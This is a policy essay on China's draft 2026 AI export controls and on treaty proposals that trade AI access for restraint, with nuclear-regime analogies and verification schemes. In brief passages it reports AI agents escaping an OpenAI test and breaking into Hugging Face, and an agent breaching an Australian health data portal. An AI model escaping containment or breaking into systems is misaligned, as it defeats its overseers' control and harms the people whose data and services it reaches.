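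Part of the confusion comes from the words "core" and "important." An industry researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted, but in the draft both words describe the data.

The exceptions for important data also show that the grounds are separate. A model trained on such data is exempt if the data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training material and the developer met further conditions, including that the model's answers do not reproduce the data. It is also exempt if the data was lawfully public. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that neither exception covers a model that meets one of the three tests on computing, size or rank.

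The computing test has little effect for now. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold comes from American policy, appearing in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and again in his administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025.

The size test matters much more, because of how Chinese companies save on chips. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

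operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in training would have required about 160 trillion tokens, ten times the 15.5 trillion Moonshot reported for Kimi K2. If K3 used all its parameters for every token, about 6 trillion would have been enough. A threshold based only on computing would therefore exclude the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese companies rely on, but one based on total parameters includes them.

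ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. No model from DeepSeek or Z.ai had exceeded that size by October, though their next ones might. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could also stay just below 2 trillion, at 1.9 trillion for example.

That would not help much if the model ranked in the top ten, and the ranking test is very loose. The rankings can come from any mainstream testing organisation or large industrial platform, in China or abroad, and the ministries don't say which ranking is decisive. They can measure overall performance, a specialised skill, training efficiency, safety, or worldwide usage. The three Chinese models that were used most on OpenRouter in October might all qualify on popularity, even if their abilities were modest.

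Including safety is odder. A model could need an export licence because it was among the ten safest in the world. That test would make sense if the drafters wanted to keep anything in which China leads, but it would make little sense if their main purpose were to keep dangerous models at home.

### Published models and online services

Foreigners could still use Chinese AI in most of the ways they do now. In the ministry's published answers to reporters, a spokesperson said the question is whether restricted technology leaves China. A model doesn't leave China when it sends answers to customers abroad.

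| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an online service, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| As weights delivered to a customer abroad | An export that needs a licence |
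| As weights the company publishes for the first time | Probably an export, with an automatic licence |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

In June, American officials had taken almost the opposite approach by restricting online access, the only way most foreigners could use Fable. China proposes to leave online access unrestricted and monitor model weights instead. Both approaches target the route that each country's leading companies use to reach foreign users, but China's would still allow companies to publish their weights.

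The proposed rules would least affect customers who use Chinese models over the internet. A foreign health ministry that did so would notice no change. If it wanted to run an unpublished model on its own machines, perhaps to keep patient records in its own country, it would have to wait for its supplier to obtain a licence. As long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, the ministry can download one instead. If they stopped, the easiest legal option would be online access, which would leave the ministry most dependent on its supplier.

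K3 exceeds the size threshold by 800 billion parameters, and it had a good case for ranking in the top ten when it was released. But the draft excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot had published K3's weights, so foreigners can continue to copy the model. The exclusion doesn't cover anything Moonshot held back, such as its training code, so sharing that with an American cloud company could still need a licence.

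It is less clear whether the rule covers K3's successor, because the ministry has not said directly whether a new model becomes public, and so exempt, as soon as a company uploads it to a public website. But the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source work, which would let a company declare the export and proceed at once. This suggests that a first release counts as an export, since a company would not need a licence if publishing the model made it exempt.

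Companies' actions since then point the same way. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October report, from a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. The account had an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, and the report covers registration, not export licensing. Still, two leading companies evidently thought it wise to tell the ministry before publishing. ChinaTalk adds that exporters are asked on the registration form to describe any export without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases.

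Chinese officials now learn of some releases before the weights are published, which is when a safety test would have to take place, but they have not announced one. They have also not put the automatic licences into effect, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on them yet. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to rush out large models before the catalogue is final. The rule is meant to manage the spread of powerful models, but it may speed up that spread for at least a few months.

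### "Shared security" and stretched security

The ministry's most serious justification was for controlling technologies that create malicious code. These could help someone attack power grids, defence companies or government systems. In the English version published by Global Times, the spokesperson said that non-state actors or other malicious users could use them to threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity". The ministry also said the controls would help keep AI under human control. The export notice thus uses the safety framing, although Beijing is better known for the access framing.

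Chinese diplomats had objected to this kind of reasoning when the United States used it. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added 80 organisations to its Entity List, 54 of them Chinese, partly to slow China's work on advanced AI. 明報's *美出口管制黑名單增54家華企* (2025) reports that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop overstretching the concept of national security and turning trade and technology into weapons. One of the listed organisations, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, described itself as a private non-profit research institute and asked to be removed from the list. In July 2026 Xi repeated the complaint about overstretching national security.

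The ministry can partly answer a charge of hypocrisy. It said the revision was not directed at any country, whereas the American list named Chinese organisations. It also published a draft, took comments, and did not restrict services or published models. In the June order against Anthropic, American officials began by imposing the restriction. The October procedure better fits the view that governments should control technology openly and no more than necessary.

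The content is harder to defend. A danger to humanity is a good reason to control software that writes viruses and hides them from antivirus programs, but a poor reason to control translation between Chinese and minority languages, voice recognition or the design of three-dimensional flash memory, all of which are on the AI list. National security might justify controls on translation and voice recognition, since China's police and intelligence services have obvious uses for them.

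The solar entries come close to what Guo complained about. The ministry justified them by saying that solar technology has uses in aerospace, defence and unmanned equipment, much as American officials say of chips. By the standard China applies to those officials, possible use on a satellite is not enough to justify requiring a licence for making solar cells.

China's ministry also said it had followed international practice, and the June order may be an example of that practice, though not one the ministry had in mind. Neither government has explained how others should tell a dangerous model from a valuable one. The Chinese draft would cover K3 because of its size, regardless of what the British and American institutes found about its hacking ability.

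### Safety, an industrial lead, or a bargaining chip

Safety concerns explain some of the draft. Besides malicious code, the ministries want to prohibit exports of methods for making germs more dangerous in the laboratory. They would also require a licence for AI that is good at finding software flaws. A government worried about terrorism would choose these items, which earn China little money. The automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, so a company could not use them to publish a prohibited malicious-code system.

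But for general models, the rules are almost the reverse of what the risks would justify. Publishing weights gets an automatic licence, even though the developer can never recall them. Delivering the same weights to one known customer, who has signed a contract and could be sued, requires an ordinary licence. If officials mainly feared misuse, they would scrutinise publication more closely than delivery to a single customer.

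China's interest in protecting an industrial lead explains that difference. A public release wins users and goodwill for Chinese technology, while a private sale may give a rival the code and methods behind it. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models, chip design, memory and computing clusters as mainly about intellectual property. It adds that Xi doesn't separate that aim from national security, since he told a study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The legal basis is also consistent with an industrial motive, because the catalogue comes under China's foreign trade law, while separate rules cover goods and technology with military uses.

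The ministry's promise to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced is further evidence that the list protects commercial advantage. A method for spreading computer viruses would still be dangerous after a better one appeared, so the promise makes more sense for trade secrets, which do lose their value. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the adjustments help stop other countries from "cherry-picking" China's advanced technologies. The Global Times commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules had led funds to demand that Chinese companies leave China, and describes an AI video company that moved its whole team to the United States. The registration duty covers such a move, since it applies when a foreigner takes control of the technology.

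Others see the draft as preparation for a negotiation. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 presented it as China's counter-attack against American limits on chips. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, a Hong Kong commentary, welcomed it as leverage to match America's. China has found such controls useful with rare earths, the metals that foreign factories need for magnets. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* describes China's other October controls, on products such as tunnel-boring machines and dredgers, as seeking similar leverage. The tunnelling controls would affect India most, because it has been building in the mountains along its disputed border with China.

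China would gain less leverage by withholding AI models than by withholding rare earths. A magnet factory uses up its rare earths and has to buy more, but a company that has downloaded Qwen can run the same file for years. Airbnb's Qwen-based agent, for example, would keep working through a trade dispute. The exclusion for published technology also gives up much of the leverage in advance. China could still withhold the next model, or the help of the engineers who built the current one. That threat would grow if American companies became as dependent on Chinese models as the House committees fear, and shrink if other open models were nearly as good.

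The desire to protect an industrial lead best explains the rules for model weights, while safety explains a handful of other entries. Bargaining is better understood as a possible later use of the system, because once exporters have to register, a government can tighten the conditions without creating a new office. If the ministry blocked all exports of a model because it had failed a biological weapons test, that would be evidence of a safety motive, whereas approving a Pakistani buyer and refusing an American one would be hard to explain as anything but leverage.

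### Whether national controls protect anyone else

A government's restrictions can benefit the rest of the world even if it imposed them for selfish reasons. If Washington keeps a dangerous model from a criminal gang, people in Ghana whom the gang would have targeted benefit too. Blomquist and colleagues expected great powers to provide some global safety this way.

Restricting access improves security only if it stops more attackers than defenders. Under the June order, a foreign bank that wanted to use Mythos to look for holes in its own software needed a licence, as a foreign thief would. A determined thief could look for an American accomplice or use a stolen account, while the bank would obey the law. Trusted-partner arrangements reduce that problem for banks in partner countries, but they make the protection a club good whose members the US government chooses.

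Competition limits the effect further. By 6 July the Commerce Department had revoked its order, and ten days later foreigners who had been unable to use Fable could use K3. Of the two countries' best models, K3 was the less capable at hacking, so a longer order might have kept the strongest tools scarce for a few months. But an export ban gives foreign defenders no information about what to repair in that time.

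In late 2026, the American and Chinese controls had little in common. Together they would protect more people than one control alone if they applied the same test of danger. The United States had restricted two named families of models and then lifted the restrictions, while China wanted to use parameter counts and rankings. The Chinese system could automatically license a model too dangerous to publish and delay a harmless one because a customer wanted a private copy.

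Poorer countries will probably notice the selective exceptions first. The Chinese ministry promised "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. Togo, which signed the founding agreement, may therefore obtain an unpublished Chinese model more easily than a neighbour that didn't. That would give governments a reason to join, but making access to some of China's AI depend on membership would be hard to reconcile with the "equal rights to develop and use AI" that China promised in 2023.

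China could still use registration to check models for dangerous capabilities. Its officials have authority over Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek that no foreign regulator has, and they now expect such companies to notify them before a large model goes abroad. They could require results from hacking and biology tests at the same time, and withhold the automatic licence if the results were bad. That would also make countries with no part in the decision safer. The ministries have not said what grounds, if any, would lead them to refuse a licence.

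## Proposals that exchange access for restraint

Governments without frontier models have little reason to give up the right to build them unless they get something in return. Several recent proposals would use a treaty to give states some of AI's benefits, such as computing power or the use of advanced models, if they accept limits on dangerous capabilities and let others verify their compliance. Most borrow from the rules governments have applied to nuclear energy since the 1950s.

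### The nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the UN General Assembly that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would supply it to others for electricity, farming and medicine. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists and helped many countries acquire research reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they don't divert that help to weapons. The shared pool of nuclear material Eisenhower proposed "did not work out as planned", according to the United Nations' final report.

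The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, turned the exchange into law. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors. The five states that had already tested a weapon keep theirs but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Article IV recognises every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge. This right resembles the equal right to develop AI that China proclaimed in 2023, but a state without nuclear weapons has the Article IV right only as long as it keeps its promise not to acquire them.

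The treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the NPT generally gets credit for keeping the number down, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing and North Korea signed and then left. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the offer of peaceful technology, because many governments also gave up the bomb under American pressure or in return for American protection.

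Civilian nuclear help sometimes led to weapons. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement didn't provide for international inspections. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but India kept running the reactor until 2010.

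Iraq had signed the NPT and admitted inspectors, who mostly visited the sites Iraq declared. Its secret weapons programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the IAEA later obtained wider inspection powers in countries that agreed to them. So the bargain can fail because a supplier attaches no inspections to its help, inspectors look in the wrong places, or a state takes the help and leaves. An AI version would have to deal with all three problems.

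### What the UN's advisers said about an agency

The UN advisory body was asked to consider a new international agency for AI but decided in 2024 not to recommend one. Its members thought governments might need an agency with powers to monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. They suggested that the time for one might have come if developers were about to build AI that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI began to show signs of "superintelligence".

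Governments could disagree about whether these conditions have been met. One could say that the agents that escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 met the first condition, and another could reply that one escape doesn't make a technology uncontainable. The advisory body left the decision to member states and suggested that experts keep watch in the meantime. Although it recommended waiting, it also warned that governments that wait for a threat to appear may respond too late.

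The agency it imagined would set safety standards, monitor systems that could threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. It would also promote "peaceful uses of AI", so like the IAEA it would both promote a technology and police it. Officials who want a country to receive computers may be slow to report that it is late in filing required documents, so an AI agency would do well to keep its assistance staff separate from its inspectors.

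Members of the advisory body called the IAEA's exchange a "grand bargain" but doubted that it would transfer neatly to AI. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials, which states largely control. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and members expected neither to be true of AI weapons. They found useful features in other institutions. The International Civil Aviation Organization's standards have force because countries can restrict market access for those that fail to meet them. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering without a treaty, relies on damage to a country's reputation. The advisory body thought that if governments ever wrote enforceable red lines for AI, they might pool research resources and share the benefits "as part of the bargain", but it did not make support from its own proposed fund conditional on accepting red lines.

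### Chips, certificates and monitored computers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only participating states could buy the most advanced AI chips. The agreement is meant to keep companies from training frontier systems in countries where the work is more likely to be unsafe or insecure. A separate international agency would develop safeguards and carry out monitoring, much as the IAEA supports the NPT, which bars its parties from exporting nuclear material to states without safeguards. The plan builds on existing American export controls, which depend on cooperation from Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

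That dependence is also the plan's strength, since a handful of governments could enforce it. But members receive permission to buy, which is valuable to Saudi Arabia but worth very little to Malawi. Unless someone also provides funding, a poor country that joins would mostly be accepting restrictions.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty under which developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation would have to pass audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause the work. States further from the frontier might receive AI resources and technology as an incentive to sign, and a joint international laboratory could be another. The paper also describes a plan by Trager and colleagues in which an international body certifies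 whole countries, and certified countries must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

Here the countries that provide the benefits also face most of the limits, because nearly all the developers above the threshold are theirs. That is fairer than the NPT, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but it is unclear why the leading countries would agree both to share benefits and to accept limits. In the review, Dennis and colleagues suggest one reason, which is that sharing may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. A country that gives away services this year may hope to sell them in five years, so recipients have reason to ask about prices before they sign.

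*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the NPT's conditional access as its model but expresses caution about safety policies that only keep models from people. It draws on earlier suggestions that groups of countries build large computing centres for the global South. Users would submit regular attestation reports, which are records of what the machines have been running. Inspectors would look more closely if a user missed a report, if the pattern of computing didn't match the declared work, if a credible outsider reported a forbidden use, or if a training run exceeded an agreed size. For example, they would examine a centre that had declared a crop-disease model but then ran all its chips at full capacity for two months.

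*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes much further. Members would promise not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and non-members would lose access that members keep. The draft denies access more as a safety measure than as a bargaining tool, because it treats a single superintelligence built by an outsider as no less dangerous than a mass nuclear exchange. If that is right, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less reassuring precedent than it looks, because it counts as a success despite four exceptions, while a single exception would defeat this agreement.

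All these schemes need a way to check whether states comply. Inspectors cannot physically measure a model's capabilities the way the IAEA can weigh uranium. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would stop models from becoming good enough to automate AI research. Computer code could make up no more than 5 per cent of the training data, and the finished model would have to score below a limit on tests of research skill. For a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Kimi K2 was, the code limit would be 775 billion tokens.

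Inspectors could sort the training data into code and other text if the developer let them see data that companies usually guard. Testing the model is harder, because a good score proves that it has a skill, but a poor one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to elicit it. The paper concedes that nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A treaty would therefore have to rely on things that inspectors can count, such as chips and computing time, which measure danger only roughly.

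### What a supplier can take back

The bargain works only if a state that breaks the terms loses something. How much it loses depends on what it received.

| What a state receives | What the supplier can do after a breach | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Stop the next payment | Whatever it has already bought |
| Training | Close its courses | The skills of people already trained |
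| Rented computing power | Cut it off at once | Its data and finished work |
| Chips | Refuse repairs and replacements | Working chips, probably for years |
| A hosted model | Close the account or block some uses | Past answers |
| Model weights | Withhold the next version | The model, permanently |

Hosted services allow the most restraint, because the supplier can see requests, refuse some of them and cut off a single ministry without affecting the rest of the country. Russia has a similar arrangement with Iran, supplying fuel for the Bushehr nuclear power station and taking back the used fuel. Published weights are closer to India's reactor, except that they can be copied thousands of times and do not wear out.

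A state could keep some of a hosted model's capability after losing access to it. If it expected to lose its account, it could save millions of answers and train its own model on them, the technique American officials accused Moonshot of using. The copy would be worse than the original. Hosting also lets the supplier see the recipient's requests, and a health ministry may not want a foreign company, or that company's government, to read questions about its patients.

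Rented computing power is a promising compromise. A ministry could run an open-weight model on it, adapt the model and keep the result. The data centre's operator could watch for very large training runs by tracking how much computing each user consumed, without reading every request. But the operator would learn little about misuse that needs few chips, such as a small team using a finished model to break into a bank. The arrangement therefore suits a treaty about building dangerous models better than one about using them.

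### The price of breaking the terms

Access is a weak threat when a good substitute is free. Say that a hosted frontier model is worth $50 million a year to a government, and that the best open-weight model, running on the same rented machines, is worth $45 million. Losing the hosted model costs the government only $5 million a year. If it stands to gain *g* a year by breaking the terms, it has a financial reason to keep them only when

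*g* < *p* × (*v* − *f*),

where *p* is the chance that the supplier notices and acts, *v* the value of the hosted model and *f* the value of the free one. With an even chance of being caught, a gain of more than $2.5 million is enough to make cheating pay.

Proponents can answer that the government still needs computing power to run the free model. If the supplier withdraws computing power along with the hosted model, and the government can't find chips elsewhere, it loses close to the full $50 million. This is a good argument for making computing power the main thing to share, and it explains why the Secure Chips Agreement concerns hardware. The threat weakens again if another country offers to rent out its machines, so the main suppliers have to act together.

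The gap between free and hosted models also matters more for some tasks than others. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts open-source knowledge "perhaps several months behind the frontier". An office that summarises letters may not notice the difference, but it matters a great deal to a bank searching its software for holes before criminals find them. Early access to the strongest defensive tools may therefore be worth more to a government than a general chatbot. But withholding those tools as a punishment would leave the state's hospitals, their patients and anyone connected to them easier to attack.

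Suppliers could also increase their leverage by no longer publishing powerful open models. A poor country would then lose the free access it has now and get it back only with conditions, and an official in Accra could fairly ask why that is called sharing. The better version of the reply restricts only models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities and leaves ordinary ones free to download. But the more useful those ordinary models are, the less a country gains by accepting the conditional offer, and I can't see how the designers of a treaty could avoid this tradeoff.

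### Promises on both sides

Recipients have good reason to worry about dependence. The form of access that is easiest to withdraw from a state that cheats is just as easy to withdraw from an honest state over an unrelated dispute. In June 2026, foreigners who had broken no treaty lost the right to use Anthropic's newest models without a licence.

The nuclear regime has a partial remedy. In 2019 the IAEA opened a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose ordinary supply fails for reasons outside the market's control. A country must meet conditions set in advance, including a clean record on safeguards, and a supplier in dispute with it does not decide whether it qualifies. An AI equivalent might be computing centres in several countries, with a published list of what counts as a breach and an independent panel to rule on cases. The centres could hold copies of open-weight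 models for members to run. Access to a frontier model would be harder to guarantee, because its developer would have to put the weights on machines it didn't control, and the developer's government would have to allow it.

Suppliers may also fail to deliver the access they promise. More than fifty years after the NPT took effect, the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and many other members regard the promise of disarmament as broken. The leading AI countries have so far promised other governments training places and voluntary funds. A government asked to accept permanent inspections could reasonably want the computing power first, or at least part of it after each inspection it passed.

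Suppliers may not punish countries that break the terms. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their usual rules, so it could buy civilian fuel and reactors without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. India was a large market and a useful partner to the United States. An AI supplier would be similarly tempted to excuse a populous country that broke the terms. Cutting off clinics and schools would also look cruel, which makes the threat hard to believe. A treaty could guarantee basic services whatever a government did and make only the most advanced access conditional. The threat would then be smaller but more credible, because carrying it out would not harm clinics and schools.

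The larger difficulty is that most countries can't build a frontier model today, so their promises not to build a dangerous one will prevent little until the technology gets cheaper. For now, the limits that matter are those on American and Chinese developers, and offers of chips or chatbots won't persuade them to accept any. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 proposal by Robinson that addresses this directly. Under it, the United States and China would immediately begin negotiating an international AI agency, which would exist in an initial form by 2028.

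### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" and create a channel for incidents, with the next exchange due by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the plan. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the ministry's only comment on the name was that it "respects the US side's wording".

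Expectations were low from the start. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes Trump as writing before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a fuller agenda, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and alert each other directly to serious incidents.

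Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for an alert channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was likely to trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital.

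The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Neither government appears to have announced by the end of November that the incident channel was working. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,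 tech disputes linger*.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on the advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent backs the restrictions and argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States was already restricting access to rented chips, which is the easiest kind to withdraw, but Bessent mentioned no offer to restore it in return for limits on Chinese models.

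Access for other countries isn't on the published agenda. "Benefits" could include it, but Bessent's list did not, and the experts who spoke to VOA didn't expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules. If the two governments agreed on how to test models before release, they would have the beginnings of the common standard that a wider bargain needs. The alerts, as described so far, would pass only between Washington and Beijing, so they would not reach countries such as Australia, which said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals.
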